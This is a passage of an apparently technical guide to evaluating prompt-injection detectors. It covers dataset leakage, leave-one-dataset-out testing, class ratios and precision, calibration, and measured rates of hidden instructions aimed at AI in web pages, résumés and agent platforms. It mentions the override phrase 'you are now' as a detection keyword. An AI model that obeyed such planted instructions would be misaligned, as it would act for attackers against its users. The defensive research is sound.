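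PIDS-Bench has a similar weakness. Shire and Kim had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every benign prompt they took from public instruction sets, but about half of the attacks appear to keep their original wording. Text that GPT-4o-mini did not write is therefore almost always an attack, and a detector could learn to rely on that pattern.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin's remedy is leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which researchers in other areas of machine learning already used. Fomin applied it to a logistic-regression probe, using the 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples described earlier. Fomin merged the 114 Gandalf prompts into Mosscap because both use the same password instructions. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only attacks, five only benign examples and six both.

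The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the probe on the other 16.
3. Score every example in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once.
5. Report the accuracy on each dataset, then pool all the scores to calculate one AUROC.

Fomin compared this with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the shuffled rows into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every test row then comes from a dataset that is also in the training data.

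| Model supplying the activations | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points, not 16.5.)

The four probes score almost the same in cross-validation, but they differ by up to nine points under LODO. The difference can be far greater on a single dataset. For example, the Llama probe caught nearly all of the InjecAgent attacks, while the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

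Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on new rows from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was new. These figures are for the Llama probe:

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
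| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safe-guard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's official test has only 116 prompts, so its small gap could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the large gaps. Half of the jayavibhav dataset is attacks, so guessing would score 50%, and the probe's 69.1% is not very far above that.

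The 99.5% on Mosscap is itself suspicious. If some Mosscap prompts are harmless, as HiddenLayer's description implies, a detector that judged their content would disagree with some of Fomin's labels. Near-perfect agreement suggests that the probe had learned to recognize prompts from the game.

Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. Fomin repeated the comparison using only datasets that contain both classes, apparently retraining the probe on those alone. The gap averaged 12.5 points over five of them. Adding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, raised the average to 41.1 points.

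### How far to trust the 0.912

The pooled AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it compares attacks scored by one probe with benign examples scored by another. The probes may not use quite the same scale, which could explain some of the fall from 0.996. Mismatched scales can't explain all of it, because the AUROC within a single dataset, where one probe scores everything, was as low as 0.655 (on BIPIA).

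Two other details probably make the LODO scores too high. When comparing models, Fomin chose each model's layer by its LODO accuracy, so the held-out results influenced the design. Fomin also found that 10.5% of examples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts shared between all-benign datasets. When two datasets share a prompt, leaving one out keeps the other copy in training, so LODO doesn't eliminate this kind of leakage, although Fomin writes that it does. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap, which seems right.

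The 8.4-point average also understates the gap for many sources. Accuracy on easy benign datasets such as Dolly is close to 100% under either method, which lowers the average.

### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

The natural explanation is that the probe relies on clues to the dataset, which stop working when the dataset is new. To look for such clues, Fomin trained a probe on the sparse-autoencoder features and took the 50 with the largest weights. Fomin then compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

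retention = lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out / weight in the full probe)

A feature that matters equally regardless of the training data has a retention near 1. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features were shortcuts by this definition. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, and would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

Removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUROC over the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin thinks other features that carry the same information replace them, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

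The problem is hard to fix, apparently because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps detect attacks. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, and LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. The effect varied a lot between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

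A lack of similar training examples probably contributes too, as with the Enron emails. Fomin's results don't separate the two causes. Either one makes the detector worse on text from a new source, so the practical consequence for an operator is the same.

Fomin tried seven standard fixes:

| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize the detector for learning anything that reveals the dataset | +0.4 |
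| Remove the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets as much weight as large ones | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign examples | 0.0 within each dataset, −0.1 overall |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the fixes came close to eliminating the gap, and the first was also unstable between runs. Class balancing could not help much because the original probe already weighted the two classes equally. Fomin did not tune the fixes exhaustively, so better tuning might improve them, but a builder shouldn't count on repairing a badly constructed dataset during training.

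### Step 1: Build attacks and benign examples from the same documents

The builder can first keep a text's source from revealing its label when making the examples, before the split. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained its probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 attacks, and made most of the attacks by inserting instructions into texts from the same two sources.

| Class | Examples | Construction |
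|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5,000 | Input texts from Alpaca, without their instructions |
| Clean | 5,000 | Wikipedia passages of 100 to 10,000 words |
| Attack | 2,500 | An Alpaca text with another Alpaca instruction and its input added at the end |
| Attack | 5,000 | A Wikipedia passage with an Alpaca instruction at a random position |
| Attack | 2,500 | An Alpaca instruction on its own |

A detector can't classify the Wikipedia texts by topic or style, because both classes share them. It also can't just check the last line, because the instructions are inserted at random positions. The 2,500 standalone instructions have no clean counterpart, so a quarter of the attacks are unpaired.

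This design creates a different shortcut because none of the clean texts contains an instruction. The probe learns to detect instructions in general, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag harmless ones. A builder can reduce this problem by adding harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting, to some of the clean texts.

On separate benchmarks, PIShield had an average FPR of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of attacks. But six of the eight attack sets also consisted of instructions inserted into ordinary task data, so the test data was fairly close to the training data. Gupta and Tembey's adapted version of the method had an AUROC of only 0.793 on one model. Pairing removes some easy clues but doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on other attacks.

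### Step 2: Remove duplicates and near-duplicates

The builder should first standardize spacing and capitalization, then delete exact copies. If the same prompt has different labels in two datasets, someone should read it and decide which label is right.

Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe the testing programs their company uses to evaluate its own detector. The programs cut each prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and calculate Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct pieces two prompts share divided by the number of distinct pieces across both. Two prompts count as near-duplicates if they score about 0.8 or more.

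This filter can miss copies of short prompts after very small changes. A 100-character prompt has 96 such pieces, and replacing one five-letter word changes nine of them. The similarity is then 87/105, or 0.83, so the filter catches the copy. Replacing two such words that are far apart lowers the similarity to 78/114, or 0.68, and the filter misses the copy.

Other projects compare texts differently:

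| Project | What it compares | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Goehausen and Sousa | Shared five-character pieces | Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 |
| Shire and Kim, for two stress sets | Weighted counts of short character sequences | Cosine similarity of 0.90 |
| Behring | Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning | Cosine similarity of 0.85 |

These cutoffs aren't comparable because each applies to a different measure. Embeddings are the most likely to catch a paraphrase, but they may also match an attack with a harmless question about the same subject. A builder should read some pairs just above and below the cutoff before deleting anything. Goehausen and Sousa warn that their method misses heavy paraphrases, translations and encoded text.

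### Step 3: Keep each family together

A builder who paraphrases examples knows which original each paraphrase came from, so they don't need a similarity filter to match them. Shire and Kim group each original with its paraphrases and disguised versions into a *seed family* before dividing the data, then keep each family in one part of the split. The same rule should apply to a clean document and its attacked copies, to translations, and to chunks of one long document.

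A builder can easily break this rule by adding another test set later. In PIDS-Bench, 208 of the 872 external hard benign prompts come from OpenAssistant and Dolly, and the training set contains paraphrases of prompts from both corpora, possibly including some of those 208. Shire and Kim report no text overlap, but an exact comparison can't match an original with its paraphrase. The remaining 664 prompts come from LMSYS, which supplied no benign training data, and DeBERTa's false positive rate was much higher on them. Training on paraphrases from the other two corpora could explain part of the difference, although LMSYS prompts also differ in content.

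The Gate AI harness includes a useful way to measure this kind of leakage. Goehausen and Sousa run cross-validation twice on 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks, once with rows assigned at random and once with related rows kept together:

leakage premium = F1 with random rows − F1 with related rows together

Both splits keep the proportion of attacks about equal in every part. An earlier version of the harness didn't do this for the grouped split, so the difference also reflected uneven class ratios.

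If the random split scores only slightly higher than the grouped split, that is reassuring only if the grouping finds most of the related rows. Goehausen and Sousa point out that if it finds none, the two splits are equivalent and comparing them is uninformative. Their headline results, an F1 of 98.5–98.7% in each of the five parts, use the random split, though the grouped result would be a better one to lead with.

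Two of their other checks are weak evidence against leakage. One scores the detector's existing predictions against shuffled labels and passes if the result is no better than chance. That would happen even if the detector had memorized every test row, because the shuffled labels have no connection to the predictions. The other trains a classifier to distinguish training rows from test rows and passes if the classifier fails. This can reveal an unbalanced split, but a random split full of duplicates would pass.

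### Step 4: Hold out whole sources

Fomin argues that LODO should be the standard way to test these detectors. It requires training the detector once per dataset, which takes minutes for a logistic regression but could take too much compute for a large fine-tuned model. A builder with limited compute can divide the sources into four or five groups and leave out one group at a time. Datasets made by the same people or with the same method, such as Mosscap and Gandalf, belong in the same group.

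Each group of held-out sources should include both attacks and benign text, so that it gives both a recall and an FPR. The builder should also choose thresholds and other settings without looking at the held-out results. (A threshold chosen on familiar sources may not suit a new one, which is a separate problem.)

LODO can be too easy when the remaining sources resemble the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so leaving out only one keeps similar examples in the training set. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. To test how a detector handles an unfamiliar kind of attack, a builder should therefore hold out all examples of that kind.

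Behring trained detectors mainly on direct injections and tested them on indirect injections, attacks through tools, harmful questions and the benign prompts in NotInject. A fine-tuned text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.993 on familiar data to about 0.38 on the new mixture, where it usually scored benign text higher than attacks. Behring's explanation is that the detector had learned the vocabulary of direct injections, which appears in NotInject's benign prompts but not in many of the new attacks. The project did not test this directly.

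However, 300 of the 412 new attacks were harmful questions, which aren't injections under the narrow definition. The 0.38 therefore comes partly from testing an injection detector on a different task. Holding out only indirect injections, with matching benign documents, would be a fairer test.

A buyer usually can't retrain a commercial detector and so can't run LODO on it. The closest substitute is to test the detector on several sources its maker did not use, and look at the worst results as well as the average.

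### Step 5: Freeze the files

Once the split is final, the builder should save the exact files and publish a checksum for each, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Shire and Kim do this for PIDS-Bench with SHA-256, a standard method. Anyone can then confirm that two detectors were tested on the same files and that nobody removed difficult examples after seeing the results.

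The record should also state which test sets share text. PIDS-Bench has 43,172 rows but only 40,479 unique prompts, because two of its stress sets reuse prompts from the main test. This reuse doesn't leak training data, but good results on the main test and those two sets are not independent evidence.

People can still train on test files after they are frozen. A developer can also test fifty versions of a detector on the same files and publish the best, which gradually fits the detector to the test. A dataset builder can keep a portion private and use it rarely, for final checks.

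### What LODO does not measure

LODO, like any test on a fixed set of attacks, doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. A detector could have the same score on familiar and unfamiliar datasets and still fail against someone who keeps trying. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defenses, and recommends adaptive testing in addition to LODO.

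A LODO result also depends on which datasets the tester collected. Each held-out dataset stands in for a new source of traffic, but a company's own traffic may be unlike any of them. LODO will overestimate performance if the public datasets have features in common that real traffic lacks, such as short English prompts and well-known attack phrases. It can also underestimate performance. For example, if an operator's assistant reads ordinary office email and the operator trained the detector on plenty of similar email, the detector may do better than it did in the test with Enron held out.

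## Class ratios in training and test sets

Holding out whole sources makes a test more realistic, but attacks still make up close to half of most test sets. Attacks are far rarer in most real traffic, so precision, accuracy and F1 there can be very different from the test results, even if recall and the false positive rate (FPR) stay the same.

### How prevalence determines precision

Prevalence is the share of inputs that are attacks. If prevalence is *p*, recall is *R* and the FPR is *F*, the detector correctly flags a share *pR* of all inputs and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

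precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is tiny, even a small *F* can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because it applies to nearly all the traffic. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the FPR is the limiting factor for such a system. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that useful precision may in some cases require an unattainably low FPR.

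Jacob and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prompt injection, and so they report recall at very low FPRs. Their own detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, catches 65.3% of attacks on the PromptShield benchmark at an FPR of 0.1%. The best earlier detector they tested, the first Prompt Guard, catches 9.4% at that FPR. With 65.3% recall and a 0.1% FPR, the formula gives:

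| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 98.6% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 87% | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 39.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.01% | 6.1% | 0.11 |

If 0.1% of requests are attacks, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks. The detector catches 653, misses 347 and raises 999 false alarms, so about three in five of its flags are wrong.

When a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is about equal to prevalence times recall, about half of its flags are false. Here that would be an FPR of about 0.065%. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector could flag only about one in 14,000 benign inputs.

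Whether 39.5% precision is good enough depends on what happens to flagged inputs. If each one goes to a slower second check, the operator pays for 1,652 checks per million requests, which is probably affordable. If the application blocks every flagged input, it blocks 999 harmless requests along with 653 attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defenses against impersonation, also ties acceptable precision to the cost of an intervention and the harm it prevents.

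The 65.3% is probably a little too high, because Jacob and colleagues set the threshold on the same data they used for the final score. They write that they should have used separate validation data. The FPR is also uncertain, since the evaluation has about 24,000 examples in total and an FPR of 0.1% therefore means at most 24 false alarms. If the true FPR were 0.2%, precision at 0.1% prevalence would fall from 39.5% to about 25%.

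### F1 and accuracy on balanced tests

On the main PIDS-Bench test, 53% of the examples are attacks and DeBERTa has an F1 of 0.988. The next table keeps DeBERTa's FPR (1.24%) and recall (about 98.7%) fixed and changes only the share of attacks.

| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 98.9% | 0.988 | 98.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.94 | 98.8% | 90% |
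| 1% | 45% | 0.61 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.14 | 98.8% | 99.9% |

F1 falls from 0.988 to about 0.14 even though the detector's error rates do not change. Shire and Kim's own precision figures are slightly lower: 89.3% when 10% of inputs are attacks, 43.1% at 1% and 7.0% at 0.1%. Accuracy stays near 99% throughout, but it is not a useful measure here because a detector that never flags anything scores higher at low prevalence.

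The class ratio can also change which threshold looks best. Shire and Kim's validation set is 51% attacks. They searched for the threshold that gave Protect AI's detector the highest F1 on that set and found 0.002, instead of the default 0.5. On the main test, the lower threshold raised recall from 85.8% to 91.3% and F1 from 0.904 to 0.929, while the FPR (inferred from those figures) rose from about 4.6% to 6.0%. If only 0.1% of the test prompts were attacks, the same change would lower F1 from 0.036 to 0.030, so the lower threshold's advantage depends on attacks being common.

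AUROC doesn't depend on the class ratio, so it doesn't show a buyer how much precision falls when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an agent. One has an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of the agent's runs are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, its precision is 0.4%.

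That detector's precision also depends on which benign examples are in the test set. At the same 2% prevalence, precision is 11.7% with only ordinary benign runs, 7.6% when hard negatives make up 27% of the benign examples, and 3.9% with only hard negatives. Interpreting a precision figure therefore requires knowing both the prevalence and the mix of benign examples.

To estimate precision at a 0.1% attack rate, a tester can measure recall on all the available attacks and the FPR on all the benign examples, then put both into the formula. The test set itself doesn't need to be 0.1% attacks. Discarding attacks to reach a realistic ratio wastes data. An earlier version of the hijacked-agent study did this, and its uncertainty interval at a 2% attack rate was 2.46 times as wide as the one from weighting for the same detector.

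### A test that is mostly attacks

A test set with too many attacks can also make a detector look worse than it would in use. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, tested four detectors on 47,611 examples, 88.2% of them attacks. The detectors were GPT-5.5 as a judge, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability. The F1 and accuracy figures below are calculated from the reported error rates at a threshold of 0.5.

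| Detector | Recall | FPR | F1, 88.2% attacks | Accuracy, 88.2% attacks | Accuracy, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 82.9% | 13.0% | 0.90 | 83% | 87% |
| Jev | 35.1% | 4.8% | 0.52 | 42% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 6.8% | 10.0% | 0.13 | 17% | 89% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 9.2% | 14.3% | 0.16 | 18% | 85% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 88% | 1% |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 12% | 99% |

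On this test, flagging every input beats all four detectors on both F1 and accuracy. When attacks make up only 1% of the inputs, all four are less accurate than a detector that flags nothing. That change in ratio raises the larger Prompt Guard 2's accuracy from 17% to 89% without any change to the model, and Jev overtakes the judge.

Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the benign inputs than of the attacks, a problem that neither accuracy figure reveals. An input that it flagged was therefore less likely to be an attack than one picked at random. The sources may partly explain this. BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks and PIDS-Bench 97% of the benign examples, so the test largely compares one benchmark's attacks with another's benign text.

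AUPRC has a similar problem when most of the test examples are attacks, because a detector that assigns random scores gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of attacks, which is 0.88 here.

| Detector | AUPRC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.977 | 8.4% |
| Jev | 0.973 | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.920 | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.908 | 0.9% |
| Random scores | about 0.88 | 1% |

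One detector has an AUPRC of 0.973 but misses seven out of eight attacks at an FPR of 1%. Lan and colleagues caution that the high AUPRCs partly reflect the 88.2% prevalence of attacks and that the pooled results describe only this mixture.

The class ratio of a benchmark can vary between studies. The BIPIA examples in the eBay study are 99.9% attacks, and Fomin's are 95%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for agents, uses 2,435 BIPIA attacks and 1,200 benign examples, or 67% attacks. A detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.999, 0.97 and 0.80 on these three versions, so an F1 "on BIPIA" means little without the class counts. The re-evaluation instead reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%, on the grounds that an operator who screens every tool output will see far more benign outputs than injected ones.

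### Calibration and deferral in the eBay study

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often inputs with those scores are attacks. For example, 90% of inputs that score 0.9 should be attacks. Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether Jev, whose makers trained it to give calibrated probabilities, would support better decisions than an ordinary classifier.

One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign input). Lower is better. Jev scored 0.440. Prompt Guard 2 86M scored 0.817 with its raw output and 0.439 after temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes scores more or less extreme without changing their order. The judge did best at 0.163. Giving every input a probability of 88.2%, the share of attacks in the test, would score 0.104, and giving every input 50%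 would score 0.25. The 88.2% guess would be useless for finding attacks, but it beats every detector because the class ratio affects the Brier score so strongly.

Temperature scaling didn't recover any missed attacks at the 0.5 threshold. Before scaling, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave the attacks it missed an average probability of about 1% of being attacks, so it scored most of them as almost certainly benign.

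Lan and colleagues also tested deferral, in which a detector decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to GPT-5.5 for review. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, every version of this system had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and all of them still blocked 41–46% of benign inputs. The blocking was mainly due to the reviewer's threshold, which the team had set to avoid missing attacks and which flagged 98.6% of benign inputs in the reviewer's calibration data.

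The version with the larger Prompt Guard 2 has a precision of about 95% on this test, but its precision would be about 0.24% if 0.1% of inputs were attacks. The 91.8% figure is also specific to this test, because a different mix of inputs would produce a different share of uncertain scores.

### Why training sets contain so many attacks

At a realistic prevalence such as 0.1%, a training set of 20,000 examples would contain about 20 attacks, too few to teach a detector the range of techniques. Jacob and colleagues therefore trained on roughly 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign examples. Attacks make up 53% of the PIDS-Bench training set, and the share can be even higher in training sets pooled from public lists, since many of those lists contain only attacks.

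Using a higher share of attacks than real traffic contains is reasonable for training, where the purpose is to give the detector enough examples of each class. It has a drawback if the builder makes room for attacks by leaving out benign text. Benign traffic is much more varied than a few thousand examples can represent, and when attacks are rare, almost all inputs are benign.

A builder can keep all the benign examples and use class weights instead. The weights make errors on the rarer class count for more during training. A common formula is:

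weight of a class = total examples / (2 × examples in that class)

With balanced weights, a training set of 1,000 attacks and 99,000 benign examples gives each attack a weight of 50 and each benign example a weight of about 0.5, so each class has a total weight of 50,000. Shire and Kim use balanced weights for their word-frequency model, although the weights make little difference because 53% of their examples are attacks. Weighting doesn't add variety, because the detector still trains on the same 1,000 attacks.

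### Correcting scores for the real class ratio

When a detector is trained on balanced data, its scores reflect a training set in which half the examples are attacks. If the scores are calibrated on that data, a simple calculation can correct them for a different attack rate using odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of a benign input.

1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1.
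2. In the 50/50 training data, the odds before reading the text were 1 to 1. The text must therefore be nine times as typical of attacks as of benign inputs.
3. With 0.1% attacks in real traffic, the odds before reading the text are 1 to 999.
4. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

So a score of 0.9 from this detector corresponds to less than a 1% chance of an attack. In general, if *q* is the share of attacks in training and *p* the share in real traffic:

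real odds = score odds × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

| Score from 50/50 training | Probability of an attack at 1% prevalence | Probability at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% |

If the builder used class weights, *q* is the share of attacks after weighting. A detector trained on 1,000 attacks and 99,000 benign examples with balanced weights needs the same correction as one trained on a 50/50 set.

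The correction moves every score in the same direction and keeps their order, so AUROC and recall at a given FPR stay the same, and the detector gets no better at telling attacks from benign text. It is mainly useful for interpreting scores, for instance when an operator wants to weigh the harm of a block against the chance of an attack.

It also relies on the strong assumption that training data and real traffic differ only in their class proportions, so that real attacks resemble the training attacks and real benign text resembles the training benign text. The earlier results on hard benign prompts and unfamiliar sources give plenty of reason to doubt this.

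Suppose attacks make up 0.1% of an application's inputs, so an operator corrects a detector score of 0.999 to a 50% probability of attack. Suppose also that the application gets many security questions of a kind missing from the training data, and that 1.5% of its benign inputs score 0.999 or more, as do 95% of attacks. Only about 6% of the inputs scoring that high are then attacks. The correction overstates the probability of an attack by a factor of about eight, even though it uses the right prevalence, because the benign inputs differ from those in the training data. Only labeled examples from the application itself can reveal this error.

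### PromptShield's tests of training data

When Jacob and colleagues trained on smaller samples, recall at an FPR of 0.1% followed the pattern described earlier, with most of the improvement coming from the first 5,000 examples:

| Training examples | AUROC | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 28.1% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 0.991 | 60.1% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.992 | 61.9% | 38% |
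| 20,000 | 0.998 | 65.3% | 40% |

AUROC hardly changes between the first two rows, but recall more than doubles. The choice of base model had an even larger effect. A DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, trained on all 20,000 examples, caught 31.5% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, about half as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 5,000 examples. The smallest model, with 61 million parameters, caught 3.1% despite an AUROC of 0.942.

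Another test removed the chat data from the training set. Jacob and colleagues set each detector's threshold on application data and then used the same threshold on chat. These are the results at the strictest setting:

| | Trained with chat data | Trained without chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on application data at 0.05% FPR | 53.7% | 70.9% |
| FPR on chat data at the same threshold | 0.06% | 0.32% |

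Which detector is better depends on the traffic. For an application developer whose inputs are 0.1% attacks, leaving chat data out of training would improve recall and raise precision from 52% to 59%. But a model provider might receive a million requests, 900,000 from chat and 100,000 from applications, with 100 attacks among the application requests. In that case, the detector trained with chat data would catch 54 attacks and raise about 590 false alarms, while the one trained without it would catch 71 and raise about 2,930. Jacob and colleagues likewise recommend the full data for general use and application data alone for a detector that will never process chat.

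Because all the chat data is benign, removing it also raised the share of attacks in training. Choosing a new threshold for each detector should cancel out a general upward shift in scores, so the missing chat content more likely caused the false alarms on chat. But none of these tests varies the class ratio on its own, so a builder can't use them to decide whether 50% attacks is better than 20%.

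### How common attacks are in practice

The prevalence figures used so far are assumptions. Researchers have measured prevalence in a few places, but they counted different things.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the largest count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses searched.

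This figure could be too low for an agent's operator, because a phrase search misses attacks in unusual wording and attackers may favor pages that agents are likely to visit. It could also be too high. About 45% of the confirmed instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information sent with a page that an agent may never read. Many of the instructions came from site owners trying to stop AI systems from reusing their content. In a wider collection of 15,387 instructions, which includes two more sources, Khodayari and colleagues classified about 4,100 as data protection and only 13 as attempts to steal data. For an operator worried mainly about data theft, the relevant rate would be much lower than 8 pages per million.

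Google also searched Common Crawl and found that most simple phrase matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. It doesn't give a share of pages, but reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the category would roughly triple in a year, so any estimate of prevalence needs a date.

Prompt injections are far more common where people have an obvious reason to manipulate an AI system. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that a study by Duke University and its partners found hidden instructions to AI in at least 1% of about 200,000 résumés from a hiring platform. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that one of its systems found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned, though the company thought the share of all résumés was probably in single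 digits. Hidden text isn't always an injection, since an applicant may be hiding extra keywords.

*Moltbook Risk Assessment* studied Moltbook, a social network whose users are mostly AI agents. It counted 506 posts with instructions meant to manipulate other agents, or 2.6% of the content. One account posted 60 of them. The assessment covered the site's first 72 hours, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*.

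In the student paper *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) found a higher rate of 10.07% in 137,014 posts and comments. Keane relied mainly on keywords, including ordinary phrases such as "you are now", and counted embedded marketing as injection, so the rate is probably too high under a narrower definition. The same method gave 0.5% and 2.51% on two other agent platforms. Keane also reports a fall in prevalence from 18.85% in an earlier Moltbook sample, but the paper's counts for that sample (4,209 of 47,735) give 8.8%, so the change looks like a small rise.

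The last column below shows how these differences would affect the precision of a detector with 65.3% recall and a 0.1% FPR. It assumes both rates are the same everywhere, though they almost certainly vary.

| Place | What the researchers or companies counted | Share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | Pages with confirmed instructions to AI | 0.0008% | 0.5% |
| Clawk, an agent platform | Items matching injection keywords | 0.5% | 77% |
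| Résumés in the Duke study | Hidden instructions to AI | at least 1% | at least 87% |
| 4claw, an agent platform | Items matching injection keywords | 2.51% | 94% |
| Moltbook, first 72 hours | Posts with instructions to agents | 2.6% | 95% |
| Moltbook, Keane's larger sample | Items matching injection keywords | 10.07% | 99% |

None of these figures applies to general traffic, because résumés and Moltbook posts poorly represent ordinary chatbot requests and office emails. Model providers could measure prevalence across far more kinds of input, but none of these studies uses their logs.

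Prevalence also depends on whether it is measured per task or per tool output. Suppose an attacker targets one agent task in 1,000, each task involves 20 tool outputs, and the injection is in one of them. The prevalence is 0.1% per task but 0.005% per tool output. At the lower prevalence, a detector that screens each output separately with the same 65.3% recall and 0.1% FPR would have a precision of about 3%.

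### Working with a range

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision at a range of plausible prevalences, and separately for groups of inputs where prevalence differs. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more concentrated. The operator of an assistant that reads email could calculate precision separately for internal and external senders, and run the slowest check only before the assistant sends money or data.

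An operator without a measurement of their own could start with 0.001% to 1%. This range is a judgment based on the scattered figures above, and a hiring platform or a site like Moltbook would need a higher one. A wide range is still useful if it leads to the same decision throughout. Jacob and colleagues' detector, for example, catches 94.8% of attacks if the operator accepts an FPR of 1% instead of 0.1%. The price of each additional attack caught depends on prevalence:

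| Share of attacks | Additional attacks caught per million inputs | Additional false alarms per million inputs | False alarms per additional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29,500 | 8,100 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 2,950 | 8,910 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 295 | 8,991 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 29 | 8,999 | 305 |
| 0.001% | 3 | 9,000 | 3,054 |

An operator who would accept up to 10 false alarms to stop one more attack should choose the higher FPR at 1% prevalence and the lower FPR at 0.1%. The break-even prevalence is about 0.3%, so this operator only needs to find out whether attacks make up more or less than that share of their traffic.

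## Measuring a detector on your own traffic and setting its threshold

An operator who knows the attack rate, recall and false positive rate (FPR) for their own application can work out how many attacks a detector will stop and how many harmless inputs it will flag. Public test sets rarely supply any of these reliably. The operator can estimate them by running the detector on live traffic for a few weeks before letting it block anything:

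1. Run the detector without blocking and log its scores.
2. Sample the logged inputs separately for each channel, such as email or web pages.
3. Have two people label the sample.
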